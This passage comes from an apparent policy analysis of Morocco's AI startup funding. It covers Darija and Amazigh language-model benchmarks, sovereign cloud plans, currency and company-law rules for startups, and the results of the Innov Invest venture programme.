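On the other two routes, salaries cost far more than computing. Ten engineers would cost 3.6 million dirhams a year. Over two years, their salaries and the chat bill would use up about 8.4 million of the 12.5 million dirhams, leaving 4.1 million for data, sales and everything else. Doubling the price of the foreign model would add 1.2 million, which would strain the budget but not exhaust it.

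Startups can also rent some models and train others. EchoNova, a Dubai company that sells a voice agent for customer service, rents its language model but trained its own speech recogniser, with more than 100 in-house annotators transcribing recordings. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recogniser got 11.7% of words wrong across standard Arabic and eight dialects, compared with 13.5% for Microsoft's system. The researchers work for EchoNova and used a private test set with no Moroccan speech, but it was sensible for the company to build only the part where its own data gave it an advantage.

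### Why Darija and Amazigh are hard

*Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic models, explains that Darija mixes Arabic with Amazigh, French and Spanish, and that Moroccans write it in both Arabic and Latin letters. Darija has no standard spelling, and speakers often switch to French mid-sentence. But most written Arabic, including most of the Arabic that models learn from, is in the standard form used for news and official documents.

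Translation tests show the effect. They often use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 10.6 when translating English into Moroccan Arabic and 23.6 into Egyptian. The low scores may be partly due to BLEU itself, which penalises correct words in unexpected spellings. When the researchers had 100 of the model's Egyptian translations checked by hand, the model scored 96 out of 100 for accuracy.

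In a 2026 competition to translate Arabic speech into English, the best entry scored 8.5 for Moroccan speech, 19.8 for Egyptian and 27.5 for Jordanian (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues 2026, *NADI 2026*). Spelling cannot explain this gap. It would matter more than the gap in written translation to a startup that wanted to answer phone calls in Darija.

Idioms are another difficulty. A Moroccan who says somebody has "dough in his belly" means the person is hiding something. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, including the former minister Seghrouchni, tested 19 models on such expressions. When the expression appeared in a full sentence, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.8 out of 5 for conveying its meaning, and Atlas-Chat, the best open-weight model, averaged 2.9. An AI model gave the scores, which agreed well with Moroccan evaluators'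 scores on a sample. Showing GPT-4.1 six examples beforehand raised its score to 4.3 at almost no cost.

Good models seem to have much less trouble with ordinary conversation. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) gives GPT-5 an average of 4.4 out of 5 for Moroccan and 4.7 for Egyptian, again with an AI model as judge. Stronger models have come out since, so a startup whose only advantage is decent written Darija may not keep that advantage for long.

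Amazigh is harder, partly because it is a group of related languages. *Awal* (2025), a project to build language tools with speakers' help, notes that people write it in the Tifinagh, Latin and Arabic alphabets. The Amazigh Wikipedia, the kind of text models usually learn from, started only in 2023.

In *DATASHI*, Monir and Baou (2026) studied Tashlhiyt, an Amazigh language with several million speakers in southern Morocco. They asked 34 native speakers to write sentences however they liked, and the speakers spelled one phrase, meaning "at that moment", as *ghakudan*, *ghakudane*, *gha kudan* and *rakudan*. They also asked five leading models of 2025 to convert such sentences to standard spelling. Even with examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 35.5% of words wrong and Mistral's large model 54.7%. Spelling conversion is a narrow task, but search, translation and speech tools all need consistently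 spelled text to learn from.

### What the Mistral partnership has released

The digital ministry set up a joint laboratory with Mistral under a memorandum of understanding, according to iAfrica. In September 2026 the partners presented their first two tools. One identifies which Arabic dialect a text or recording is in, with a focus on Darija. The other is a version of Voxtral, Mistral's speech recogniser, that transcribes everyday Moroccan speech, including switches between Darija, French and English.

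It is less clear whether startups could use them yet. Le360's *Maroc Digital 2030*, based on the ministry's communiqué, said the tools would "soon" be open source. The government portal Maroc.ma's *وزارة الانتقال الرقمي وMistral AI تطلقان حلولا للذكاء الاصطناعي تدعم الدارجة المغربية* instead announced an open-source launch. Whitehead's *Morocco Releases First Open-Source Darija AI Tools From Mistral Partnership* (2026) also reported them as released, but noted that the partners had not published a download location, the training data, any test results or a licence, which a company needs to know before it can safely build a product on a model.

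The missing test results matter especially for the dialect identifier, because such tools often work well only on recordings like those they were trained on. In the 2026 competition, the organisers' system identified 81% of dialects correctly on familiar kinds of recordings and 29% on new ones. The best entry managed 56%. A useful test of the Voxtral tool would compare its error rate with those of commercial rivals on phone calls from several regions of Morocco.

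The 10,000 hours of transcribed Darija speech that Rahhou described in November may be the more valuable help. If an hour of audio took six hours to transcribe at 40 dirhams an hour (both assumed), a startup would pay 2.4 million dirhams to produce the same collection, about a fifth of its investment. The ministry would pay only once to supply every startup. Researchers have already published the 458,000 Darija instructions used to train Atlas-Chat. The planned National Data Factory would organise public-sector data, but published accounts don't cover whether startups could use it, or on what terms.

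### The sovereign cloud and Dakhla

A sovereign cloud is computing power that customers rent over the internet and that stays under national control. The government's October 2026 programme promises one that stores Moroccan data in Morocco and reduces dependence on foreign companies, Le360 reported, citing L'Economiste.

Oracle has opened a cloud region in Casablanca and plans a second in Settat, according to The North Africa Post's *Morocco’s Data Center Boom Raises a Power Question*. A startup can therefore keep its customers' data in Morocco, but Oracle, an American company, runs the machines and has to obey American law.

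The state's own facility is further off. In January 2026 the strategy included a 50-megawatt site as part of the sovereign cloud. Six months later, the ministry signed a memorandum with Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment. *Le Maroc s'allie à Vertiv pour un data center souverain* (Kerboute, 2026) still described the 50 megawatts as a prospect. The privately owned Nexus and Naver project near Casablanca might provide computing power sooner, since its target is 36 megawatts by the end of 2027.

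The Dakhla data centre would be ten times the size of the sovereign one. Le360's *Dakhla, futur hub africain des données avec un data center vert* compares its planned 500 megawatts to the combined capacity of all the data centres now operating in Africa. It would run on wind and solar power and also serve African countries on the Atlantic coast that lack their own facilities. *Le Maroc, futur leader continental africain des data centers et de l'IA* (Berthier, 2026) reports that several public institutions approved the launch in April 2026.

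The centre would use 4.38 terawatt-hours of electricity if it ran at full power all year, about 9% of what Morocco consumed in 2025. Water for cooling is also a concern because the country is dry. El Español's *Marruecos cambia de estrategia* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum figure of up to 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt, which would put Dakhla's maximum at almost 13 billion litres. Air cooling or closed circuits would need much less. Dakhla is in Western Sahara, a disputed territory that Morocco administers, so some foreign customers may prefer to keep their data elsewhere.

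Moroccan startups hardly need a data centre as large as Dakhla. Training GemMaroc used about 26 kilowatt-hours, which Dakhla would use in a fifth of a second at full power. allAfrica's *Morocco Attracts Data Center Investments Despite Power, Demand Gaps* (2026) reports that domestic demand for cloud and AI computing is limited and that industry executives see the country's data centres as an export business, mainly for Europe. Dakhla should be judged as an export project, and it might succeed as one.

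Helping startups pay for computing would be much cheaper. Giving each of 160 startups a credit of 500,000 dirhams to spend with any cloud company would cost the ministry 80 million dirhams, a fifth of the 400 million it has earmarked for the catalytic scheme. But most of the credit would go to foreign companies, at least until Morocco had a competitive cloud of its own.

### The Jazari institutes and the supply of engineers

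The Jazari institutes are meant to train people, do applied research with companies, share data and digital platforms, and help new AI businesses get started. The government wants one in each of Morocco's 12 regions, with a hub in Rabat called Jazari Root. It announced that the first would be in Guelmim-Oued Noun in the south and the second in Nador in the north-east. An institute in Dakhla is to work on AI for energy systems. In Fez, three ministries and several universities signed a founding agreement for an institute focused on industry, iAfrica reported.

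Le360's account of Rahhou's November speech doesn't name the four parts of the network that should open soon. An institute can evidently be announced or founded before it has students. If one opened in 2027 with a two-year course, its first graduates would reach startups in 2029, too late for the new funds' first investments. Shared computers and data could help sooner.

The training targets are hard to compare. The strategy aims to train 200,000 people by 2030, while the October programme is meant to train 100,000 young graduates every year. If both counted the same people, Morocco would meet the 2030 target in two years. The yearly figure probably covers digital skills in general. A short course in using AI tools is also very different from the training needed to build them.

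Morocco has people who can build language models. Most of the GemMaroc team worked at Moroccan institutions. A team from Mohammed VI Polytechnic University won the 2026 competition's task of identifying what Tunisian Arabic speakers wanted, with 76% accuracy.

Keeping such people is the harder part. At the end of the 2010s Saïd Amzazi, then education minister, said more than 600 engineers left Morocco each year. That figure is old and covers every kind of engineer, so it does not reliably show how many AI specialists leave now. Engineers can also earn a foreign salary without emigrating, by working remotely or for foreign technology firms in Morocco, which compete with startups for staff. In Paris, Rahhou named two of these firms, Capgemini and ALTEN, as success stories, according to Le Reporter.

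If a foreign employer offered $5,000 (49,000 dirhams) a month, a startup that matched it for ten engineers would spend 5.9 million dirhams a year instead of 3.6 million. Its 12.5 million dirhams would last just over two years instead of nearly three and a half, before any other costs. Most startups can't match such offers and have to give employees shares instead, which are worth something only if somebody eventually buys the company.

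### The state as a customer

A first large customer can do more for a startup than a grant, because it shows other buyers that the product works. Ghita Mezzour, the digital minister before Seghrouchni, announced 240 million dirhams to encourage purchases from local startups and give them outsourcing work, morocco24 reported. That would pay for 120 contracts averaging 2 million dirhams each. It is unclear how much of this the government has spent, and the startup budget Seghrouchni presented in 2025 had no separate line for it.

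Rahhou's plans could create more demand. He wants public bodies to test AI for handling files, analysing data and drafting documents, then measure its effect on productivity, service quality and waiting times before using it more widely. If the ministry published the results, a startup could show them to its next customer as independent evidence.

But the ministry may do much of the work itself. It is developing an assistant to guide businesses through official procedures and another to search laws and help draft new ones. It also builds and trains some of the tools for its AI marketplace, which serves public bodies. A Moroccan startup that sells an assistant for accountants could have to compete with a free one from the government, whose fund is meant to support such startups. The ministry could avoid this by building the shared parts, such as a reliable database of Moroccan law, and buying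 the finished products from companies.

Public contracts also create cash-flow problems. A startup with ten engineers pays 300,000 dirhams a month in salaries. If a ministry took six months to pay an invoice, the company would need 1.8 million dirhams to cover salaries while it waited. A rule requiring public bodies to pay startups within 30 days might help them as much as a larger purchasing budget.

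### Producing AI or importing it

Rahhou told parliament that Morocco should develop AI technology, not just consume it. In Paris he said the kingdom wanted to develop the whole chain, from infrastructure to finished products.

Under current plans, much of that chain would still be foreign. The first phase of the Nexus project will use Nvidia chips, according to iAfrica's *Morocco Lands $1.2 Billion AI Data Center Project* (2026). Oracle runs the Casablanca cloud region, and Mistral supplied the speech recogniser. GemMaroc depends on Google for its underlying model and for the translation of its training data.

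If a startup rents a model, the supplier can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, and the startup's product may stop working the same day. An open-weight model that the startup has downloaded keeps working on any suitable computer, even if its developer never releases another. A country that runs foreign open-weight models on its own machines is therefore much safer than one that rents everything, although it would still need foreign chips when the machines wore out.

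The main argument for building applications first is financial. The nine funds would have about 2 billion dirhams to invest, a sixth of the 12 billion planned for the Nexus project alone. Invested in applications, that money could finance 160 companies, and demand from their customers would show what computing power Morocco needs. A hospital buying software to read X-rays, for example, cares whether the software works and probably not who made the chip it runs on.

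However, if an application startup charges 1 dirham per chat and pays 0.49 dirham to a foreign supplier, almost half its revenue leaves the country. The supplier could also launch a rival product.

There are also good arguments for owning infrastructure. Courts, hospitals and the tax office hold records that they may not want to send to a foreign company. Foreign governments can restrict chip exports. Large AI companies may improve their models' Darija because tens of millions of people speak it, but they have less reason to spend money on Tashlhiyt. Data centres also take years to build, so a country can't get one quickly when it urgently needs it.

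These are reasons for the state to pay for infrastructure, but only weak ones for a venture fund to do so. A fund has about ten years to make a profit, and it can't charge for national security. The startup funds should probably back applications, while the ministry pays separately for language data, public tests of Moroccan models, and a modest amount of secure computing for sensitive records. The 50-megawatt centre fits that purpose better than Dakhla.

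Startups can reduce their dependence without waiting for either. A company that rents a foreign model could test its product on an open-weight one every few months. If the results were nearly as good, it could switch when the price rose. If they were much worse, investors would at least know how much the company relied on one supplier.

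## Company law, foreign currency and the sale of shares

A startup that rents an American AI model has to pay in dollars, and its investors get their money back only when somebody buys their shares. Moroccan law affects both. In October 2026, the World Bank said Innov Invest had exposed difficulties with access to foreign currency, company law and the protection of minority shareholders. These difficulties prompted reforms that the Bank considers unfinished, Le360 reports. Morocco has made the clearest progress on currency, but finding buyers for the shares may be harder than resolving any of these difficulties.

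### Paying foreign suppliers

Moroccan exchange control is based on a decree of August 1949, which in principle requires authorisation for any transaction in foreign currency. In practice, the Office des Changes, the exchange control authority, lets banks approve most ordinary payments, as Eddekkaki explains in *Exchange Control Regulations in Morocco 2026*, a guide from a Casablanca accounting firm. The authority's current rulebook took effect on 1 January 2026.

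Companies have a yearly allowance for buying software or cloud services online. Before the rules changed, the founder Meriam Bessa complained that startups could get only about $100,000 a year for all such foreign expenses, according to Launch Base Africa's *Why Morocco’s 2026 FX Reform Matters More Than Another $100m Funding Round* (2026). The new rules double the allowance to 2 million dirhams (about $204,000), but only for startups with a label from the state's Digital Development Agency (ADD). New companies and those that pay little tax get at least 50,000 dirhams, which L'Economiste's *Travel, education, online shopping, real estate* describes as a way to give them access to foreign digital services.

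The label therefore makes a big difference to how much a startup can use a foreign model. The earlier estimate for a customer-service startup renting one was half a dirham per chat. At that rate, 2 million dirhams would pay for about 4 million chats a year, while the 50,000-dirham minimum would pay for about 100,000, which that startup would use up in a month.

Startups can pay in two other ways. The 2026 rules abolished the fixed list of service imports that banks could process on their own authority, according to Le360's *Réglementation des changes*, so a startup with a contract and invoices can probably pay a large cloud bill by bank transfer, outside the allowance. This won't work for suppliers that accept only cards. A startup with foreign customers can also pay from what it earns from them. Residents must normally sell any foreign currency they receive within three business days, but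 exporters may keep up to 70% of the revenue they bring home in foreign currency or convertible dirhams, according to Le360's *À Casablanca, Bank of Africa éclaire les opérateurs économiques sur les nouveautés*.

So a company selling to French hospitals has much less trouble than one selling to Moroccan clinics, even if both use the same model. Driss Benchikh, head of the Office des Changes, plans further easing in 2026 and 2028, according to Le Reporter's *La simplification du cadre réglementaire au cœur de la stratégie 2025-2029*.

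Foreign services have also become more expensive for some buyers. Since 11 June 2026, foreign digital platforms have had to charge Moroccan value added tax on subscriptions, Challenge reports. At the standard rate of 20%, that would add about 118,000 dirhams to a yearly bill of 590,000. A startup that charges the tax to its own customers should be able to deduct most of this, but may have to wait for the money.

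### Taking the proceeds abroad

Foreign investors face fewer restrictions than the startups they invest in. If the investors bring in foreign currency through a Moroccan bank and the bank records the investment, they may later take the full proceeds of a sale out of the country, including any profit, after tax. According to Eddekkaki's *Foreign Investment in Morocco*, a Moroccan buyer pays in dirhams, which the seller's bank converts, while a foreign buyer can pay the foreign seller abroad, so no currency has to pass through Morocco. The foreign buyer also inherits the right to take money out later.

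There is no cap on these transfers, and investors don't need the authority's prior approval. Barakat and Soudi's *IGOC 2026 Dividend Transfer* gives the usual wait as five to ten business days once the bank has a complete file, which includes proof of the original currency transfer, the registered deed of sale and a receipt for any capital gains tax. Losing the proof of the original transfer could be expensive for an investor who sells ten years later.

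A legal right to dollars is useful only if the country has dollars to sell. Morocco's reserves reached $48.6 billion in 2025, enough for 6.2 months of imports, according to an African Export-Import Bank report cited in the Direction générale du Trésor's *Brèves économiques Maroc* (2026). A startup sale that sent $4 million abroad would barely reduce them. The state doesn't guarantee the exchange rate, however, so a foreign investor can make a profit in dirhams and still lose money in dollars.

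### Company law and minority shareholders

A venture fund usually owns 10% or 20% of a startup, so the founders can outvote it. They might pay themselves too much, or sell their own shares to a buyer who doesn't want to buy anyone else's.

Moroccan company law gives a small shareholder limited power to block changes to a company's articles. In a *société anonyme*, the usual form for larger companies, such changes need two-thirds of the votes, so an investor needs more than a third to block one alone. In a *SARL*, the cheaper form that most small firms choose, the threshold is three-quarters. But an owner of a SARL also needs the other owners' consent to sell to an outsider, which is awkward for a fund that plans to sell its shares. A 2021 reform made a third form, the *société par actions simplifiée*, practical for startups by allowing individuals to set one up, which previously only companies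 could do. Its owners can write most of their own rules.

Venture investors use a shareholders' agreement to add terms that company law doesn't provide. It may let them sell on the same terms as the founders, or let a majority force everyone to sell so that a buyer can acquire the whole company. It often also gives them a liquidation preference, so they recover their investment from a sale before the founders receive anything. If a founder makes a deal that breaks the agreement, a court might award damages years later instead of undoing the deal. Investors therefore care how much of the agreement they can put into the company's articles, and how quickly a court would enforce it.

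Morocco had already made substantive reforms to protect investors, including foreign ones, according to the World Bank's *Financing Innovative Startups and Small and Medium Enterprises Project* (2017), the appraisal for Innov Invest. The Bank still named minority protection as a difficulty after running the programme, which suggests that general reforms were not enough for venture deals.

The 2026 currency rules removed one obstacle to selling a company by allowing Moroccan residents to promise foreign buyers compensation for problems that come to light after the sale. Buyers usually ask for this promise because they take on a startup's unpaid taxes and any lawsuits along with the company. Without it, a careful foreign buyer would offer less or walk away. A fund that gives the promise near the end of its life may have to hold back some of the proceeds in case the buyer makes a claim.

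### Why founders register a parent company abroad

Some founders avoid much of this by creating a parent company abroad, such as in the US state of Delaware. The parent owns the Moroccan company, which employs the staff, and investors buy shares in the parent. Investors get contracts and courts they know, and the parent can keep the money it raises in dollars and pay the cloud bill itself.

Founders often have little choice but to register their companies abroad. Foreign accelerators such as Y Combinator and 500 Global supported much of Morocco's seed-stage activity, while large local investments in later rounds remained scarce, according to ITWeb Africa's *Morocco start-up funding soars to $95m*. Y Combinator invests only in companies registered in a few countries, which do not include Morocco.

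The 2026 rules help more with the opposite arrangement, a Moroccan parent with a foreign subsidiary. Ordinary companies need three years of activity and audited accounts before they can invest abroad, up to 200 million dirhams a year. ADD-labelled startups can skip both conditions and invest up to 10 million dirhams, as Barakat explains in *Moroccan Investment Abroad*. This allowance covers investments such as opening a sales office in Paris. Software subscriptions come under the separate online allowance, although Launch Base Africa presents the 10 million allowance as deciding whether a founder can buy American software. The 10 million allowance belongs to the company, so it doesn't give a founder living in Casablanca a right to own the parent in Delaware.

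A foreign parent also makes it harder to pay employees in shares. Residents may send abroad at most 10% of their net salary to buy shares in a foreign parent. An engineer who takes home 25,000 dirhams a month could spend 30,000 dirhams a year. Exercising options that cost 90,000 dirhams would take that engineer three years, unless the company let employees pay from the proceeds of a sale.

### What counts as a "Moroccan" startup

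According to the partners' April 2026 statement, carried by Le360, the nine funds are to invest in "Moroccan startups with an international vocation" (translated). The statement does not define the term. The 2024 call for managers asked only for substantial ties to Morocco. A Delaware company with 40 engineers in Rabat would pass that test but might fail one based on where the parent company is registered.

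Even if the contracts allow foreign parent companies, a Moroccan fund can put only part of its money into them. Under the 2024 currency rules, a fund's combined foreign-currency accounts and securities could not exceed 50% of the money it had collected in dirhams, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). If the 2026 rules kept that limit, a fund that raised 280 million dirhams locally could hold up to 140 million in foreign companies. The limit used to depend on the value of the dirham securities a fund already owned, so a new fund could not have made its first investment in a foreign parent.

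A fund could instead buy shares in the Moroccan subsidiary, but then it might not share in the proceeds when somebody bought the parent. It would need a contract that let it swap its shares for shares in the parent before any sale.

The tax code defines a young innovative company, for a tax break for investors, but the definition would suit the funds badly. The company must be less than five years old, have yearly sales below 5 million dirhams and spend at least 30% of its deductible costs on research and development. Many companies ready for a Series A round would already exceed the sales limit. Only one corporate investor used the tax break in 2025, according to Le360, citing L'Economiste. In early November 2026 the employers' federation and the digital ministry agreed that Morocco needed a common definition of a startup, for public contracts as well as state support. It would be sensible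 to settle the question of foreign parent companies at the same time, before the fund managers sign their contracts.

### Who might buy the shares

ITWeb Africa reported that Morocco had recorded only four significant startup exits in three years. An exit is any deal that lets investors turn their shares into money. If a third of the 160 companies that the nine funds might finance were sold during the funds' last five years, that would mean about 11 exits a year.

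If the funds owned 15% of each company when it was sold, the companies would have to sell for about 16.7 billion dirhams ($1.7 billion) in total to return the 2.5 billion that investors had put in. A few very large sales could bring in most of that amount, but Morocco has little record of such sales.

Investors most commonly exit when a larger company buys the startup for its product, customers or engineers. In 2022 the Nigerian car-finance company Autochek bought KIFAL Auto, a Moroccan used-car platform, for an undisclosed sum. Buyers and sellers usually keep prices secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge a fund. When two investors sold their stake in the Egyptian delivery company Bosta in 2026, they announced an annual return of 75% but named neither the buyer nor the price, according to allAfrica's *Egypte*. At that rate, 10 million would become 17.5 million in one year or about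 54 million in three, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much they made. The sale was the fifth exit since 2023 for one of the two, Beltone Venture Capital. This single Egyptian firm may have had more exits than the whole Moroccan market in a similar period, although the Moroccan count includes only significant ones.

A fund can also sell its shares to a later-stage fund. This pays the early investors without waiting for someone to buy the whole company, but the later-stage fund must eventually find a buyer too. In the Moroccan scheme, such sales could create a conflict of interest, because FM6I and CDG are supposed to invest in funds for every stage. If a Series A fund bought shares from a pre-seed fund, public money would be on both sides, and a generous price would make the pre-seed fund look successful at the Series A fund's expense. The contracts could allow these sales only if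 an outside investor also buys on the same terms. A founder might also buy back a fund's shares, but founders rarely have the money unless the company is profitable, and by then the fund may prefer to wait for a better offer.

Only a few startups could realistically list on the Casablanca stock exchange. Cash Plus, a payments company, was about twenty years old when it listed in late 2025 and raised 750 million dirhams. The exchange has an alternative market for smaller firms, but a fund may struggle to sell its shares there. If investors traded 500,000 dirhams of a company's shares a day and a fund could sell a fifth of that amount without pushing down the price, it would take 400 trading days to sell a stake worth 40 million dirhams.

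### One investment from start to finish

Suppose an American investor and one of the startup funds back the same Moroccan AI company in 2028. All figures except the exchange rate and the tax rate are invented.

The American's bank converts $1 million into 9.8 million dirhams and records the transfer. The fund invests the same amount. Each receives 10% of the company, and the founders keep 80%. In 2030 a Series A investor pays 49 million dirhams for new shares that make up 20% of the company after they are issued. The two early investors now own 8% each, worth 19.6 million dirhams at the Series A price, and the founders own 64%.

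In 2034 a French software firm buys the company for 500 million dirhams.

| American investor | Amount |
|---|---|
| 8% of the sale price | 40 million dirhams |
| Capital gains tax, 20% of the 30.2 million gain | 6.04 million dirhams |
| Left after tax | 33.96 million dirhams |
| Converted at 9.8 dirhams to the dollar | $3.47 million |

That is a return of about 23% a year. If a tax treaty exempted the gain, the investor would keep $4.08 million. If the dirham had weakened to 10.8 to the dollar by 2034, the proceeds after tax would be worth $3.14 million. The startup fund also receives 40 million dirhams.

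Suppose the best offer is 60 million dirhams. If it were divided by ownership, the founders would get 38.4 million, the Series A investor 12 million and the early investors 4.8 million each. But if liquidation preferences pay the latest investor first, the Series A investor recovers all 49 million, the early investors split the remaining 11 million, and the founders get nothing after six years of work. The founders would then have good reason to refuse, and a buyer who wants the whole company needs their 64%. Even if a contract lets the investors force a sale, the buyer probably wants the founders to stay, so the investors would do well to offer them part of the price.

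## What earlier state-backed venture funds achieved

Morocco has already run a smaller version of the catalytic scheme. In 2017 Tamwilcom launched Innov Invest, a programme that used a $50 million World Bank loan to back privately managed venture funds. The programme brought in more than twice as much private money as planned and earned the Bank's top rating. But the published results don't include the funds' returns, and they can't show how many of the startups would have found investors anyway.

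### The shortage Innov Invest addressed

In 2015, startups received barely 6% of equity investment in Morocco, according to a World Bank retrospective reported by Le360. Most needed between $20,000 and $3 million. The country's 22 private equity managers invested an average of $4 million per company, the World Bank wrote in its 2017 appraisal, and banks wanted collateral. Tamwilcom, then called the Caisse Centrale de Garantie, guaranteed bank loans, but mostly for companies with revenue and at least three years of history.

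Earlier attempts to help younger companies had gone badly. Two funds, Dayam and the first Maroc Numeric Fund, spent all their capital on new companies and kept nothing for second investments. They expected private equity firms to provide the next round of funding, but those firms rarely invested less than $2 million, so companies that outgrew the first funds had nowhere to raise more money. The Bank also blamed investment committees whose members came from banks, pension funds and insurers and did not understand early-stage companies.

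Tamwilcom had then put 175 million dirhams into each of two larger funds. One reserved only 10% of its money for newly created companies and the other up to 20%. The rest was for established firms.

Tamwilcom already had a guarantee, Damane Capital Risque, that covered up to 75% of the losses of funds investing in small and medium-sized firms. The Bank listed this guarantee among the risks to its own project, warning that such guarantees make cautious investors even more cautious and may tempt managers to gamble or neglect the companies they own. Innov Invest therefore rewarded investors for success.

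The catalytic scheme again covers investors' losses, an approach the Bank now speaks well of. This only partly contradicts its earlier warning, because a thin layer of first-loss cover leaves investors to bear any losses beyond it, whereas a 75% guarantee covers most of what they could lose. The warning is still a reason for the ministry to keep the layer thin.

### How the programme worked

The World Bank approved the loan on 10 March 2017, with 25 years to repay it and a five-year grace period. The plan was to spend $42 million on investment, $6 million on grants, interest-free loans and mentoring, and the rest on administration and fees. Part of the $42 million could also be lent interest-free to companies the funds had chosen.

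Tamwilcom promised about 100 million dirhams each to the Azur Innovation and SEAF Morocco Growth funds, about 50 million to Green Innov Invest and 42.5 million to Maroc Numeric Fund II, according to Oxford Business Group's *Regulatory support, state-backed financing and improved infrastructure paving the way*. Each fund had to match the public money with capital it raised itself. The Bank's detailed terms were stricter, limiting Tamwilcom to a third of any venture fund's capital for the life of the fund.

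Private investors in the new funds were to receive part of the state's gains, up to a ceiling based on how much they had contributed, but would lose this bonus if they left before the fund's ten years were up. INSME's *The Innov Invest Fund in Morocco* presents the unequal sharing as a way to make up for the lack of tax incentives for investors. The state also agreed to provide a grant covering its share of the management fees and the extra cost of handling many small deals.

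The Bank did not expect the state to profit overall after these concessions, but argued that jobs, exports and tax revenue would justify the cost.

Private managers chose the companies. Under the Bank's terms, each fund had an investment committee of six outside experts, none of them public officials, and a deal needed two-thirds of their votes. Tamwilcom could not vote on or veto investments, but it had the right to approve some major decisions and could leave a fund that changed its strategy. The companies had to be registered in Morocco, which was not a requirement in FM6I's 2024 call.

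### The results so far

The table compares the main targets in the 2017 appraisal with the results that the Bank and Tamwilcom announced in autumn 2026.

| Measure | Target in 2017 | Result announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private capital mobilised | $30 million | More than $70 million |
| New public-private funds | 2 | 4 |
| Companies receiving equity | 60 | About 40 |
| Entrepreneurs helped | 200 with grants or loans, 100 with mentoring | Nearly 1,000 |

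The programme also led to more than 4,000 direct jobs, and companies run by women received 27% of the finance, Le360 reports. Tamwilcom says it resulted in more than 40 patents and that the Bank gave it a final rating of "Highly Satisfactory", according to Le Site Info.

On these numbers, Innov Invest did well at raising money but invested it in fewer companies than its target of 60. The Bank may have lowered that target during the programme, or counted companies that received equity outside the four funds. If it did neither, the programme received the highest available rating despite reaching only two-thirds of one of its main targets.

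Most of the more than 500 startups in Tamwilcom's larger figure did not receive venture capital. Tamwilcom puts its total grants, loans and investments at more than 590 million dirhams. If that includes the 500 million that the four funds invested, the other 460 or so startups shared about 90 million, an average of just under 200,000 dirhams each. That is about as much as the largest grant in the original plan, $20,000, which can pay for a prototype but not a team.

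The Bank's figure of $70 million in private capital includes money that private investors put directly into the startups the funds backed, as well as money they put into the funds. This probably explains why it is more than the four funds' total investment, which is about $51 million at November's exchange rate, including the state's share.

It is unclear how strictly the Bank applied the word "private". Azur Innovation Fund's first closing raised 350 million dirhams from investors including the African Development Bank, the German state bank KfW, Morocco's public energy agency, commercial banks and an insurer, Africa Global Funds reported. The Dutch Good Growth Fund, which invests Dutch government money, supplied €7 million, or about a fifth of the total. If Tamwilcom's 100 million dirhams was part of that closing, Tamwilcom and the Dutch fund together provided about half of the total, not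 counting the other three public investors.

The Bank's definition requires private funding, so none of that foreign public money should count. But in the same appraisal, the Bank describes 277 million dirhams in an earlier Moroccan fund as a "private contribution", although the contributors included KfW, the European Investment Bank and a public pension fund. If the Bank again counted public money as private, commercial investors supplied less than $70 million.

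### What the results leave out

The Bank lent the money and rated the outcome, and Tamwilcom ran the programme. They both know far more about it than anyone else and benefit from its success. The Bank has since used the approach in eight projects in the region, worth more than $500 million in total, and recommends Morocco as a model in its retrospective, allAfrica reported.

The biggest omission is the funds' returns. It is too early for final returns, because the funds can run for ten to fifteen years. But managers value their holdings regularly, and Tamwilcom could publish a combined figure without revealing any single company's value. That figure would be useful even though the Bank never meant to judge the programme on profit, because private investors do, and if the first four funds lose money, the next nine will find it harder to raise capital.

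The published results don't include failures either. Having no failures in a venture portfolio of 40 companies would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that the managers had chosen safe businesses that a bank might have financed.

In an early outline of the project, the World Bank planned to measure the share of companies whose sales rose in the year after they received finance. By the time of the appraisal, the main indicators counted companies that had introduced or improved a product. This is a much easier test, because a company can introduce a product without increasing its sales.

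Innov Invest has a better record on speed. Tamwilcom invited venture managers to apply in January 2017, and by mid-2018 a first 12 startups had secured money through the program, according to Oxford Business Group. Some may have received only grants or loans, but the startup funds still have no signed contracts two and a half years after their own call.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the programme. The Bank proposed surveys asking investors whether they would have invested without the state, and asking rejected founders whether they had gone ahead anyway, but the published results do not include the answers. Such answers would be imperfect, since a founder who received money has reason to call it essential, but they would be better than nothing.

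One piece of evidence suggests that Innov Invest made investors more willing to back early-stage companies in Morocco. In 2017 the IFC had no plans to make such investments, but it later joined Proparco in one of the four funds. However, the IFC had helped design the programme, so it is hardly a typical investor.

In an interview with allAfrica, Tarik Haddi gives public-private programmes, including Innov Invest, most of the credit for the growth in Moroccan venture investment between 2022 and 2024. He points out that investment across Africa fell from $5.2 billion in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2025, so Morocco was not simply following a continental trend. Haddi is an interested party because he runs Azur Innovation Fund, but his argument is reasonable. The evidence against it is that much of the seed-stage activity depended on foreign accelerators, as ITWeb Africa noted, and that Moroccan venture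 investment fell sharply in 2026.

Innov Invest did not close the early-stage funding gap. When the partners signed the catalytic agreement in November 2025, Seghrouchni said that too many promising companies still struggled to grow because investors were wary of early-stage risk, according to WeeTracker's *Morocco Launches State-Backed Mechanism to Close Funding Gap in Startup Ecosystem*. The Bank had described much the same problem eight years earlier.

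### Repeating it on a larger scale

After fees, the nine new funds would have about 2 billion dirhams to invest, four times what the Innov Invest funds have invested. They would need to make 32 investments a year, compared with eight a year for the earlier funds if those made their 40 investments over five years.

Raising the money looks more manageable. Tamwilcom promised the four funds 292.5 million dirhams, or about $29 million at the exchange rate of the time, and the programme attracted $70 million of private capital, about $2.40 for each public dollar. At the same ratio, the startup funds would reach 2.5 billion dirhams with about 735 million from the sponsors and 1,765 million from third parties. FM6I and CDG would have to contribute about 390 million of the sponsors' share, on top of the ministry's 347 million.

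So the plan could work with investors who are no more enthusiastic than last time, but it needs many more of them, or more money from each, because 1,765 million dirhams is about two and a half times the $70 million that Innov Invest attracted. The ratio also overstates how well the earlier programme raised money for funds, since any money that went directly into startups would not count towards a fund's size.

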